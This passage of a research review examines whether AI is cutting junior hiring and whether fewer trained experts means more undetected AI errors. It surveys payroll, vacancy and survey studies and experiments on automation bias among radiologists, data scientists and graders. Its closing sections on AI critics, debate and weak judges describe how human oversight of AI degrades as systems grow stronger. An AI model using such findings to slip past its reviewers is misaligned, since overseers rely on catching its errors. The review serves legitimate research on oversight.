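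Two of Ide's extensions make the outlook less gloomy. Automating routine tasks that teach novices nothing, such as formatting an index of exhibits, doesn't slow learning. And an expert with three novices may teach each of them better than an expert with four. In the example with twelve novices, nine still work for the three best experts, so if each of the nine learns enough extra, the next generation could be as skilled as before. New technology can also create tasks for novices. If AI gave every associate a new task that machines couldn't do, the best experts would hire more associates and growth would rise. It's not obvious what those tasks would be in law, but in finance, electronic spreadsheets automated arithmetic and gave junior analysts formulas to audit.

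### Promotion, hiring freezes and learning effort

Ide briefly describes three other papers from 2026 that add mechanisms he leaves out. Afrouzi and colleagues study how automation and new tasks affect learning by doing and the step from worker to manager. An associate who has learned less by doing may take longer to become a partner, or never become one, so a firm could run short of supervisors even if it hires as many beginners as before.

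Friebel and colleagues study how AI changes the number of juniors a firm wants per senior, and find hiring freezes and a period of oscillation. For example, a firm with 100 partners and 400 associates might decide it needs only 200 associates. If it doesn't want to dismiss anyone, it stops hiring until enough associates have left or been promoted. Several years later, it has almost nobody ready for promotion. A researcher who studied the firm during the freeze would overestimate the permanent loss of junior jobs, and one who studied it during a later catch-up in hiring might conclude that there had never been a problem.

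Acemoglu and colleagues model learners rather than firms. In their model, AI agents can replace the effort people put into learning, which erodes the stock of public knowledge. An associate who can get a good answer from an agent has less reason to work it out herself. If what people learn also adds to what others can draw on, each person who stops working things out makes learning slightly harder for everyone else. This could happen even in a firm that hires plenty of juniors and gives them excellent mentors, so keeping junior jobs wouldn't be enough to prevent it.

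### Expertise as a by-product of shared work

The apprenticeship models assume the third premise, that the knowledge comes only from junior work, and don't test it. In Garicano and Rayo's model the junior gets her knowledge from the senior she works for, and in Ide's main model a novice who doesn't work alongside an expert learns nothing. The models do address the fourth premise. They explain why firms might cut junior work even when everyone would be better off keeping it, if expertise does come from that work.

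Ide supports the assumption by citing Emanuel and colleagues (2026), who used office closures and later return-to-office rules at a large American company to compare engineers who sat near experienced colleagues with those who didn't. Younger engineers who sat near them received more feedback and later wrote better code. This is good evidence that working near experts helps. But the engineers who sat elsewhere were still doing engineering work, so the comparison can't show how much either group would have learned from deliberate practice with an expert's feedback. Ide also regards solo trial and error as a possible but inefficient substitute for a mentor, and in his appendices, people can develop skill through independent innovation.

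*Some Simple Economics of AGI (2026)* instead separates practice from production. It treats active practice as time spent mainly on gaining experience rather than producing output, as in mock trials in legal training. Low apprentice wages are then a form of tuition. If such practice works, a grant or loan could replace the income that AI takes away. In Ide's main model, funding a practice programme without experts would achieve nothing. A government that wanted more good supervisors would have to pay the best experts to take on novices, and the supply of those experts would still be limited.

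## Payroll, vacancy and employer data on junior hiring

In the economic models, firms have reason to hire fewer beginners once AI does routine work cheaply. The most detailed evidence that American firms have begun to do so comes from ADP, which runs the payroll for employers of more than 26 million people. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP's records to track monthly employment by age and occupation up to June 2026.

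### What the payroll records measure

The three economists kept only firms with records for every month since January 2021, so that a firm joining or leaving ADP wouldn't look like hiring or firing. This left 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month. ADP sorts job titles into standard occupations. About 30% of the records have no title, and the economists filled in missing titles from the same worker's other records where they could.

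The economists ranked occupations by AI exposure mainly using scores that Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024. Those scores come from asking GPT-4, a language model, whether a system like itself could at least halve the time each task takes. A task counts fully if the model alone would be enough, and half if it would also need other software. The economists then divided the occupations into quintiles, from least to most exposed. They also used the Anthropic Economic Index, which measures how people actually use AI. It sorts conversations with Claude by task and separates automation, where the user hands the task over, from complementary use, where the user works on it with Claude.

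Both measures describe whole occupations. A first-year associate and a partner at her firm are both lawyers, so they get the same score even though the associate spends far more of her week on contract review. Lawyers have relatively low exposure for an occupation that can be done from home, while software developers, bookkeeping clerks, receptionists and bank tellers have high exposure. The mix of occupations matters for the four-premise argument because some exposed occupations train people for expert roles and others mostly don't. For example, a bank that stops hiring young tellers isn't obviously losing its future supervisors of AI.

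### Why 13%, 16% and 19% aren't a series

Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, the number of 22-to-25-year-olds working in the two quintiles of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11%. In the other three quintiles it grew by about 10%. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). About half of that gap is an actual decline, and the rest is growth that didn't happen.

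The 19% isn't directly comparable with the headline figures in earlier editions of the paper, which put the relative decline at 13% in the first edition, in August 2025, and 16% in November (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025). Those figures came from regressions that compared more and less exposed jobs within the same firm, so that a bad year for the whole firm wouldn't look like an effect of AI. The 19% is the simple comparison above, without that adjustment. On the simple measure, the gap was already 15% in July 2025, when the first edition's data ended, so it widened by four percentage points over the next eleven months.

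Brynjolfsson and colleagues now emphasise the simple comparison because it requires no modelling choices, but it no longer guards against explanations that involve particular firms. In their summary of the new edition, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), they acknowledge that the adjusted estimates still point in the same direction but have become more sensitive to how they specify the regression.

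The 19% also depends on the assumption that exposed occupations would otherwise have grown as fast as the rest. Nobody knows whether software companies, for example, would have added young workers at the same rate as hospitals. The best reason to take the comparison seriously is that employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10% in the two most exposed quintiles. A general slump in those occupations would probably have hurt them too. There is also no sign of mass job losses, since employment across all ages rose by 6% in the whole sample and by 4% in the most exposed quintile.

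### Fewer hires at the same pay

The gap opened because employers hired fewer young workers, not because they got rid of the ones they had. Since 2022, the rate at which workers leave or lose their jobs has fallen throughout the sample, and for young workers it fell at least as much in the most exposed quintile as in the least exposed one. Ahn and Carollo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, found something similar in government surveys, where the rates of finding and switching jobs fell more for workers with high AI exposure than for other workers.

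Employers in the ADP data don't seem to have cut junior pay before cutting junior jobs, as a law firm might do with its associates. Starting pay for young hires, adjusted for inflation, had no obvious relationship with AI exposure. The records leave out bonuses and shares, and pay may adjust more slowly than hiring. If pay doesn't adjust at all, beginners can't keep their jobs by accepting less, even in occupations where pay is far above the floor of zero in Ide's model.

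The decline also depends on how people use AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations that differ by one standard deviation, a typical amount, in the share of their AI use that automates work. In the more automated occupations, the change in employment since November 2022 was about 10 percentage points worse for workers aged 22 to 25, 4 points worse for those aged 26 to 30, and less than 1 point worse for those over 40. Complementary use was not associated with lost junior jobs. They consider this age pattern their most direct evidence on how AI might be causing the decline.

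The economists suspect that AI replaces codified knowledge, the kind people learn from textbooks and written procedures, and makes tacit knowledge more valuable. Employment of mid-career and senior workers grew faster in occupations that rely more on tacit knowledge, even after controlling for education. This would support the idea that experienced people have knowledge that AI lacks. But the economists measured tacit knowledge largely by how much work experience and on-the-job training an occupation requires, so the result may show little more than that experienced workers did well in occupations that require experience.

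### Interest rates, education and the pandemic

Brynjolfsson and colleagues make no causal claim and give several reasons for caution. Employment in the more exposed occupations followed an unusual path in the years before ChatGPT. Young workers' employment in the most exposed quintile rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed until mid-2020, when the pandemic hit shops and restaurants harder than offices. This relative employment has since fallen by about 30 points, to about 17 points below its level in 2018 and 2019. The earlier gain had disappeared by late 2022, so a return to normal can't explain the decline after that.

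Rising interest rates are a popular alternative explanation, because the Federal Reserve started raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Controlling for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates hardly changed the estimated gap. The sensitivity measure uses data from before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss the effect of higher rates on software companies. But the gap kept widening after rates peaked and then fell, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation.

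Education is a more serious problem. Without controls, the change in young workers' employment was 18 percentage points worse in the most exposed quintile of occupations than in the least exposed. Controlling for the share of college graduates in each occupation reduces the gap to 9 points. In the larger set of firms with records since 2021, the same control reduces it from 19 points to 6, which is no longer statistically significant. Exposed occupations employ many graduates, so something that hurt young graduates in general, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, could look like an effect of AI. But if AI is best at what colleges teach, controlling for education removes part of AI's real effect, and the payroll records aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

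This uncertainty is greatest for occupations where more than 70% of workers have a degree, which matter most here because most future lawyers and engineers will come from this group. Young workers' employment in these occupations fell overall, with little difference between more and less exposed occupations. Either AI has reduced junior hiring across graduate work in a way that the exposure scores can't capture, or something else caused the decline.

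The gap is also larger in ADP's records than in national data. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed quintiles was 13 points in ADP's data and 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households, where the margin of error includes zero. The results are close within professional, information and financial services, with a gap of 21 points in the survey and 23 in the payroll data. They differ most in education, health and public administration, where young workers in the survey did better in the most exposed occupations. Some of the difference may come from changes in how the Census Bureau weights its respondents. ADP's sample also has too many large firms, so it could miss beginners who found work at small new ones.

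According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, Tucker (2026), at the Census Bureau, found a similar pattern by age and industry AI exposure in government administrative records, and a limited role for interest rates. This is useful confirmation because the records are nationally representative. But industry is a less precise measure than occupation, since software companies employ receptionists and hospitals employ programmers.

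### Remote work as a rival explanation

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, argue that many researchers have mistaken an effect of remote work for an effect of AI. The office occupations most exposed to AI also tend to be the most exposed to remote work, with a correlation of 0.77 (1 would mean identical rankings). Remote work could plausibly make beginners less attractive to employers, because supervising them at a distance takes more of a senior's time and they learn more slowly. For example, the engineers who sat near experienced colleagues got more feedback.

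Lambert and Schindler used 243 million records of new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. When they examined exposure to remote work or exposure to AI alone, an increase of two standard deviations was associated with a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. Two standard deviations is roughly the difference in exposure to remote work between a carpenter and a financial analyst, so about one in twenty analyst hires switched from junior to senior relative to carpenters. When they included both exposures in the same regression, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often statistically indistinguishable from zero. They also found fewer junior hires where firms had actually advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022.

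When two rankings are this similar, a regression can attribute an effect to whichever one is measured more accurately. Lambert and Schindler tested this with simulations and concluded that the AI scores would have to be implausibly inaccurate to produce their result. Brynjolfsson and colleagues then followed the same method as closely as they could with ADP data, and AI exposure still predicted a lower junior share of hires. The disagreement may come from the data, since Lambert and Schindler used online CVs and classified jobs by seniority, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues used payrolls and classified workers by age. Jobs that can't be done from home offer a partial test, because some of them, such as bank teller and receptionist, have high AI exposure. Among these jobs, young workers' employment also grew more slowly where exposure was higher, so remote work is unlikely to be the whole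 explanation.

If remote work is the main cause, the fourth premise is wrong about the cause, but a profession that hires fewer beginners still trains fewer experts. The problem would be easier to fix, though. Lambert and Schindler call their result a cause for optimism because managers can learn to supervise beginners who work from home. A firm can't solve the problem that way if a beginner's work has lost its value.

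### Firms that adopt AI

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, looked for firms that had started to use generative AI, rather than scoring occupations. They searched job advertisements for "GenAI integrators", people hired to build the technology into a firm's work, and found 10,433 firms that had advertised for one by March 2025. These made up 3.7% of the firms in their data but about 16% of the employment. They then used LinkedIn CVs to compare junior and senior employment at these firms with employment at firms that hadn't advertised such a job.

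Junior employment followed the same trend at adopting and non-adopting firms from 2015 to 2022. It then fell by about 9% within six quarters at the adopting firms relative to the others, while senior employment showed no break in trend. As in the ADP data, the main cause was slower hiring. Junior separations also fell, and promotions rose slightly. Hosseini and Lichtinger also tested whether junior employment at adopting firms reacts differently to unexpected changes in monetary policy and found no evidence that it does.

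The decline began in early 2023, within months of ChatGPT's release, when few firms could have automated much. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over. If those firms were too optimistic about AI, junior hiring could recover. Firms that advertise for AI integrators may also have been reorganising anyway. When Hosseini and Lichtinger instead followed each firm from its first such advertisement, junior employment started to fall about two quarters later and was down 8% after eight. There was no significant difference before the advertisement, which makes a coincidence less likely.

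They also found that after 2023, tasks that AI can do became less common in adopting firms' advertisements for junior jobs. Seniors' usual tasks didn't measurably move into those jobs. This is some of the most direct evidence for the second half of the fourth premise, that nothing replaces the lost work. But advertisements can miss changes in the work, since a partner can give an associate harder contracts without mentioning them in an advertisement. Westby and colleagues (2026) found that the remaining advertisements for junior software jobs ask for more experience and problem-solving. That could mean that beginners do more demanding work, or only that firms want beginners whom somebody else has already trained.

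The strongest evidence against a large effect comes from Denmark. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations about their use of AI chatbots, and linked the answers to government employment records. Most employers encouraged their staff to use chatbots. Yet comparisons of users with non-users, and of workplaces that invested in chatbots with those that didn't, showed no effect on earnings or hours. The estimates rule out changes of more than 2% after two years, and early-career jobs were no exception. The paper's 2026 version, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, reports the same null results.

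This study measures actual use, a big advantage over exposure scores. But comparing workers who use chatbots with workers who don't leaves out the people who weren't hired. Comparing workplaces is more relevant, since a workplace that stops hiring should end up with fewer hours worked. The surveys date from late 2023 and 2024, before AI agents could complete long tasks. Timing can't be the whole explanation, though, because the gap in the ADP data was already substantial by 2024.

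### Other countries and unemployed graduates

Results from other countries are mixed too. Lodefalk and colleagues (2026) studied job postings and the make-up of employment in Sweden, with attention to monetary policy. Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors*, count the Swedish study among those that find declining employment or hiring of young people in exposed occupations. For Germany, they report that Arntz and colleagues (2026) found a negative association between AI exposure and the employment of 20-to-29-year-olds, but it wasn't statistically significant after accounting for remote work and the recession. Arntz and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to the recession. Ando and colleagues (2026) used online vacancies from 110 economies and found that vacancies in exposed occupations fell relative to others after ChatGPT's release, but the fall wasn't significantly larger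 for junior posts than for senior ones.

Graduate unemployment is a poor guide to whether professions are training fewer people. In June 2026 the rate for recent American graduates was 5.7%, compared with 4.1% for all workers, according to OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026). Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment* points out that graduates' position relative to other workers had been getting worse for years before firms widely adopted generative AI. Rost and Stephany report that Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no significant relative increase in unemployment among recent graduates. This doesn't contradict the payroll data, because a law graduate who can't find a legal job and manages a restaurant instead counts as employed, even though she isn't learning to review contracts.

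### What managers plan to do

Hiring data can't show why a manager turned a beginner down. Rost and Stephany studied this with an experiment in a German business survey sent to chief executives. In mid-2026, managers at 1,435 firms imagined that they needed extra capacity for tasks that beginners usually do. A random half read that the tasks were standardised, such as maintaining data or doing simple research. The others read that the tasks required professional judgement and knowledge of the context, such as preparing individual recommendations.

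The managers then rated how likely they would be to use AI instead of hiring a beginner, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). The average was 3.2 for standardised tasks and about half a point lower for complex ones, or 0.54 points lower after adjusting for differences between firms and managers. The ratings for entry-level work therefore depended on how hard it was, which suggests that firms have more reason to keep hiring beginners if they give them harder work. But even for complex tasks the average was close to the middle of the scale, so many managers weren't ruling out AI.

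They also wanted people to check the results. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average importance of human review was 4.3 for standardised tasks, and 0.15 points higher for complex ones. Rost and Stephany had expected this to create demand for experienced staff, who can do the reviewing. It didn't. Before reading about the tasks, managers had said how they thought AI would affect their hiring over the next two years:

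| | Fewer hires | No effect | More hires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry-level employees | 31% | 63% | 6% |
| Experienced employees | 25% | 65% | 10% |

Managers who expect AI to reduce hiring of experienced people outnumber those who expect it to increase such hiring by more than two to one. Perhaps they think AI will save their current experts enough time to check its output. They may also not have considered who would check it, since the survey didn't ask. Either way, their answers don't fit a simple story in which firms replace juniors with AI and compete for seniors to supervise it.

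Stated plans are weak evidence of what firms will do, and these cover only the direction of hiring, not the number of people. Managers may also blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. Among firms with falling revenue that expected further declines, 42% thought AI would reduce their entry-level hiring, compared with 29% of firms with steadier or mixed revenue.

### From missing juniors to missing supervisors

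None of these sources records how much a junior learns. ADP's entry for a 24-year-old is the same whether she read four hundred contracts last year or approved four hundred AI-generated lists. It also doesn't show which expert trained her, which matters a great deal in Ide's model.

Some of the missing juniors may enter the profession later. A graduate who can't get a job at 23 might stay at university and start at 27, becoming an expert four years later. Researchers will be able to test this as these graduates get older. If the graduates never enter exposed occupations, the employment gap should move into older age groups. For workers aged 26 to 30, the change in employment is about 5 to 7 percentage points worse in the most exposed quintile than in the least exposed, depending on which firms the sample includes, and only the larger figure is statistically significant. Many people in that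 age group started work before 2023, so it's too early to tell whether the missing juniors are only delayed.

Even a permanent loss would affect the supply of experts slowly. In the earlier example, careers last forty years and people become experts after ten. If that profession hired 11% fewer beginners from now on, its number of experts would stay the same until 2036, then fall by about 0.4% of today's number each year until it settled 11% lower in 2066. Experts could offset the whole decline by retiring almost four years later. With 19% fewer beginners, they would have to work about seven years longer. The decline in hiring that Brynjolfsson and colleagues have measured so far would therefore leave too few supervisors only if it grew much larger, each beginner learned much less, or demand for people to check AI work increased.

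## Experiments on who catches errors in AI output

A shortage of trained lawyers leads to more undetected AI errors only if trained lawyers catch more errors than other people. Experiments in data science and radiology have compared reviewers who know the work well with those who know it less well.

### A model that predicts its own definition

Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, watched 20 professionals at a large technology company attempt a task from a real hiring process for data scientists. The participants had 30 minutes and an AI agent to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. They were told in the instructions that the dataset didn't record who had left, so they had to construct a proxy for leaving and work out what conclusions a model based on it could support.

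If someone just pastes in the instructions, the agent builds the stand-in from certain columns of the data and then predicts it from the same columns, which data scientists call label leakage. For example, it might define a leaver as anyone who works long hours and attends few meetings, and then predict leavers from their hours and meetings. The model's reported accuracy is about 90% or more, but it has only recovered the definition.

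Ma and colleagues classified eight participants as experts and twelve as novices, based on their self-rated experience and confidence in data science. Some of the novices were senior designers or engineers. Two graders scored each participant's notebook, the document containing the code and results, for completeness and validity. An interview then tested whether participants understood what they had built, such as which features the model used and how the stand-in was defined.

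| | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Ran the full analysis and produced example outputs | 2 of 8 | 6 of 12 |
| Average validity | 59% | 50% |
| Average understanding | 51% | 22% |
| Models with label leakage | 4 of 6 | 7 of 9 |
| Participants who recognised the leakage problem | 2 | 0 |

The novices' notebooks were about 15 points more complete on average, but the novices understood less of what was in them. Two designers submitted notebooks that met every completeness requirement but scored zero on understanding. No novice scored above 60%. Some experts scored much higher, but three of the eight scored zero, so Ma and colleagues conclude that expertise raised the highest understanding scores but not the lowest. One low-scoring expert had handed the whole task to several agents and ran out of time before reviewing the result. A data scientist who understood everything had completed only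 an eighth of the notebook.

With only 20 people, these averages are very imprecise. The reported spread of scores implies a margin of error of nearly 40 points on the 29-point gap in understanding, so even that gap could be due to chance. If one more expert had built a circular model, the experts' leakage rate would have been higher than the novices'. The time limit also matters. Job applicants had several days for the same task, and experts with more time might have finished and found the mistake.

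The sample was small, but four experts in it built circular models without noticing, so expertise doesn't guarantee that someone will catch errors. Participants who kept more control over the agent understood more but finished less. Experts more often broke the problem into steps and questioned the agent's choices, but novices may not get the same benefit by copying them. One designer spent the session asking the agent sensible questions, built almost nothing, and couldn't recall the specifics afterwards.

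All the participants then reviewed a flawed analysis without using AI. Seven in ten objected that it left out people who hadn't adopted the software tool it was studying. But nobody noticed that it treated correlations of about −0.005, which is practically zero, as a negative relationship. Catching that error requires comparing the text with the numbers.

### Radiologists who see a wrong suggestion

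Radiology provides clearer evidence on experience. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious a breast scan looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct rating.

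| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestion was right, the three groups of radiologists did almost equally well. When it was wrong, the most experienced group was more than twice as likely as the least experienced to give the correct rating. This supports the premise that catching errors takes knowledge of the work. But the most experienced group still misrated more than half of the scans where the AI was wrong.

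*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, calls this the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias but cautions against applying the figures directly to practice. The AI system was simulated, and few hospitals would keep one that was wrong on 12 of 40 scans. The experiment also didn't test radiologists reading the scans unaided, so it can't show how many of the mistakes they would have made anyway.

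Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, asked nine radiologists to look for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, in 20 brain scans. They read each scan once with a commercial AI product and once without it, at least four weeks apart. In half the scans, the AI had marked a harmless spot as an aneurysm. Without the AI, both the least and the most experienced readers dismissed these spots with certainty 63% of the time. With the AI, the least experienced readers did so 23% of the time, while the most experienced stayed at 63%.

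So the beginners could often judge these spots correctly but changed their minds when the software disagreed. The experienced readers may have resisted it because of confidence as much as knowledge, or simply because they had the seniority to overrule a machine. With three readers in each group, one unusually stubborn specialist could have made a large difference. The AI did help the beginners find real aneurysms, as they found 69% without it and all of them with it.

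A reviewer can check a false alarm at the spot the AI system flagged, but has nothing to check when the system leaves something out, as with the worthless liability cap. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026) describes a pilot study of this problem at the University of Nottingham. Ten trained mammography readers typically detected 71% of a set of cancers when they worked alone, but only 39% when they read the same scans six weeks later with an AI tool that had missed those cancers. Eye-tracking showed that they looked at these scans slightly less intently with the tool. But they became better at dismissing its false alarms.

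Two other studies had conflicting results on experience. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) tested 20 radiology residents on written cases and found that those at the higher training level were far less susceptible to automation bias, with an odds ratio of 0.09. That would be a very large benefit from a few more years of training, but a sample this small can easily exaggerate the effect. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (2023) found no significant difference in errors between radiologists with more and less experience of reading mammograms. On balance, the radiology studies suggest that experience reduces automation bias, but they don't reliably show how much.

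### Twelve experts and 26 planted errors

Radiologists in these experiments saw the AI's opinion before recording their own. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) reversed the order. Twelve people with teaching experience watched 12 teaching videos and scored each on ten criteria, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI system's scores and reasons, rated how far they agreed, and could change their own scores. Dong and colleagues had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. They warned the participants that the AI could be wrong but didn't mention the planted errors.

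The experts caught 44% of the 26 planted errors, meaning they disagreed with the false score. They caught 51% of the scores that were too generous and 40% of those that were too harsh. Larger errors were easier to spot, but even when the false score was four points off, the experts caught only 55%. They also disagreed with 10% of the correct scores. If an AI system gave 100 scores and five were wrong, an expert with these rates would object to about 12 scores, only two of which would be wrong.

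The experts seldom revised their own ratings, changing 21% of them where the AI's score was planted and 17% where it was correct. Dong and colleagues take this as a sign that noticing a problem doesn't lead people to act on it. But an expert who has already given a sound score should keep it when the AI suggests a bad one. Recording their own judgement first may have protected these experts from the kind of influence that Kim and colleagues saw in beginners, but it may also have led them to ignore some good advice. Confirming this would require an experiment that varied whether experts recorded their judgement before or after seeing the AI's score.

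The study had no novices for comparison, and Dong and colleagues removed planted errors that required outside subject knowledge. The experts' scores also varied a good deal before they saw the AI's scores, so some apparent failures may be differences of opinion. However, one unplanted mistake was factual, in a biology video that placed the copying of DNA in the wrong phase of cell division. The AI system flagged it, but all 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it.

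These experts knew how to teach but didn't necessarily know biology, so "expertise" has to mean knowledge of the specific subject under review. Extra reviewers don't help much either if they all lack the same knowledge. If two reviewers each catch 44% of errors independently, together they catch 69%. But if neither knows when a cell copies its DNA, the second doesn't help catch errors about it.

### Checking by doing the work again

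Forming an opinion before looking at the AI's answer takes about as long as doing the job, but people who know the job seem to check this way even when they don't have time. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran workshops with 12 students and researchers who had graded work in computer science or psychology. Each group had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for two exercises with 41 answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer.

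Most participants started by grading every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's. They soon found this inefficient and frustrating. One knew the job was to oversee the AI but explained that the layout of the answers had triggered "old habits of grading exams". On reflection, participants in all four groups preferred to check only some answers. They suggested checking unusual answers and those with zero or full marks, where they expected the AI to do worse, and cases where an unfair mark would make a student fail.

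Only someone who can do the work can check it from scratch, which is probably the simplest reason to expect experts to catch more errors. But a firm that pays lawyers to review every contract this way saves little by using AI. Reviewers who check only some of the work need to know where the AI tends to fail and which mistakes would do the most harm. Experience of grading helps them judge the harm, but is much less help in predicting where the AI will fail. Faas and colleagues didn't measure how many wrong grades participants found, so it's unclear whether their later strategies work better than their first one.

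### Reviewers who couldn't have done the work

People without knowledge of the work might still catch errors if someone who has that knowledge turns it into a simple check. To catch label leakage, for example, a reviewer could compare the columns that define a leaver with the columns the model uses to predict one, and look for any that appear in both. This check requires no training in statistics, but it catches only the fault it was designed for.

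Managers can also change what a reviewer has to read. Thareja, Ruth and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Computational Reproducibility on the FABRIC Testbed*, used an AI agent to repeat published experiments and had it write a detailed plan before writing any code. A researcher could then spot an unsuitable statistical test without reading code. Reviewing the plan requires less programming skill, but the researcher still has to know the science.

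Another option is to train reviewers in how AI systems fail. Dratsch suggested to RSNA, in *AI bias may impair accuracy*, that hospitals could show users how certain the system is about each output, teach them how it reasons, and make them feel accountable for their decisions. A general warning may not be enough. In the 2023 pilot study *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, researchers tried to influence radiologists' attitudes toward AI suggestions before they read the scans, but this made no significant difference. Training in specific failures, with feedback on real mistakes, might help more.

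The most ambitious proposal is to have AI systems criticise AI output. This could help because finding an error is often much harder than confirming it. A non-lawyer is unlikely to connect the cap on page 12 with the definition on page 50, but might follow the point if an AI critic showed the two passages side by side. Once the AI system had flagged the mistake about cell division, anyone could have checked it in a textbook.

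Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested simple forms of AI help on people who lacked specialist knowledge. In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online chose between two possible answers to difficult questions. They could discuss each question with GPT-4, which was right on 75% of them. They knew it was usually, but not always, right. Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. This made them more accurate on questions the model had got wrong, but gave no overall advantage. In the second experiment, participants checked the model's longer answers by searching online. They became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. Research guidance from the model gave no overall advantage either.

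In an earlier, more encouraging experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022), people working with a language model did better than either the model or people alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that on factual questions, participants were less likely to be right if they had exchanged more than one message with the model. They suspect that many people gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. If so, people contributed their own knowledge rather than skill in questioning the model, and that knowledge helps less as models learn more.

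Recchia and colleagues also cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) of 106 experiments. Where people were better than the AI at a task, people and AI together did better than either alone. Where the AI was better, the combination usually did worse than the AI alone. A weak reviewer can therefore be worse than no reviewer, because she overrules correct output and accepts errors.

In a more hopeful result, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that debates between AI systems helped people correct their judgements about ten scientific and technological discoveries that require specialist knowledge. Results for AI judges were mixed. In one condition, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though the fall wasn't statistically significant.

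*A large language model for complex cardiology care* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which general cardiologists used a language model on cases normally sent to a more specialised colleague. The cardiologists reported clinically significant made-up content in 6.5% of the model's responses. They usually spotted such mistakes, and there were fewer errors overall with their oversight. General cardiologists are far from novices, but the result suggests a reviewer may not need to be the best at the job.

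AI critics can also miss the same errors as the system they check. In the study by Ma and colleagues, one novice had agents criticise each other's work and another asked the agent to check its notebook against the requirements. Both notebooks were complete, but neither novice learned that the model was circular. The study's graders also used an AI system to suggest scores. Most of their corrections were to its scores for model building, where it sometimes missed leakage. Earlier research cited in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that larger models are better critics, but their own output is also harder to criticise. In another study it cites, every oversight method tested worked less well as the system under review got stronger. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using such methods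 in production.

### Where the reviewers got their expertise

These experiments compare people with and without expertise, not different ways of acquiring it. Very experienced radiologists have read many thousands of scans without AI, but they have also passed specialist exams, learned which of their patients were ill, and stayed in a profession that some less able classmates may have left. Any of these could explain why they resist a wrong suggestion more often. In the data-science study, the expertise score combines years of experience, confidence, and how often people do the work with and without AI, so it can't separate hands-on practice from the rest.

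The results from Dratsch and colleagues don't show why the very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating more often. They may have done so because they had spent years reading scans unaided, in which case trainees who always read with AI may never do as well. Or they may have done so because they had seen many difficult cases and learned the outcomes, an experience a hospital could give trainees from its archive. Trials in which novices learn to program with or without AI and are then scored on debugging come closer to testing whether the knowledge comes only from junior work.

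## Trials of novices who learn with AI and are tested without it

Suppose a law firm wants to know whether new associates learn less when an AI system reads the contracts first. It could choose at random which associates get the system, then after six months have them all review the same contracts without it. Random assignment would make the two groups about equally able at the start, which nobody can assume of radiologists with different amounts of experience. The review would measure the associates' unassisted skill, and a second one some months later would show how much of it they had kept.

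Researchers have run a number of trials along these lines, though often with students and usually after only an hour or two of learning.

### A new programming library in 35 minutes

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports the trial that bears most directly on supervising AI. Its participants were 52 programmers who used Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. In one, they wrote a timer that prints every passing second while other functions run. In the other, they retrieved a set of records and dealt with any that were missing. Everyone could read the instructions and search the web. Half also had a chat assistant running on GPT-4o, which could see their code and would write a complete solution if asked.

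Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI. Its 14 questions, worth 27 points in total, covered how the library works, what a piece of code does, and what is wrong with it. Shen and Tamkin left out code writing because syntax errors, which a quick search can fix, would have affected the scores.

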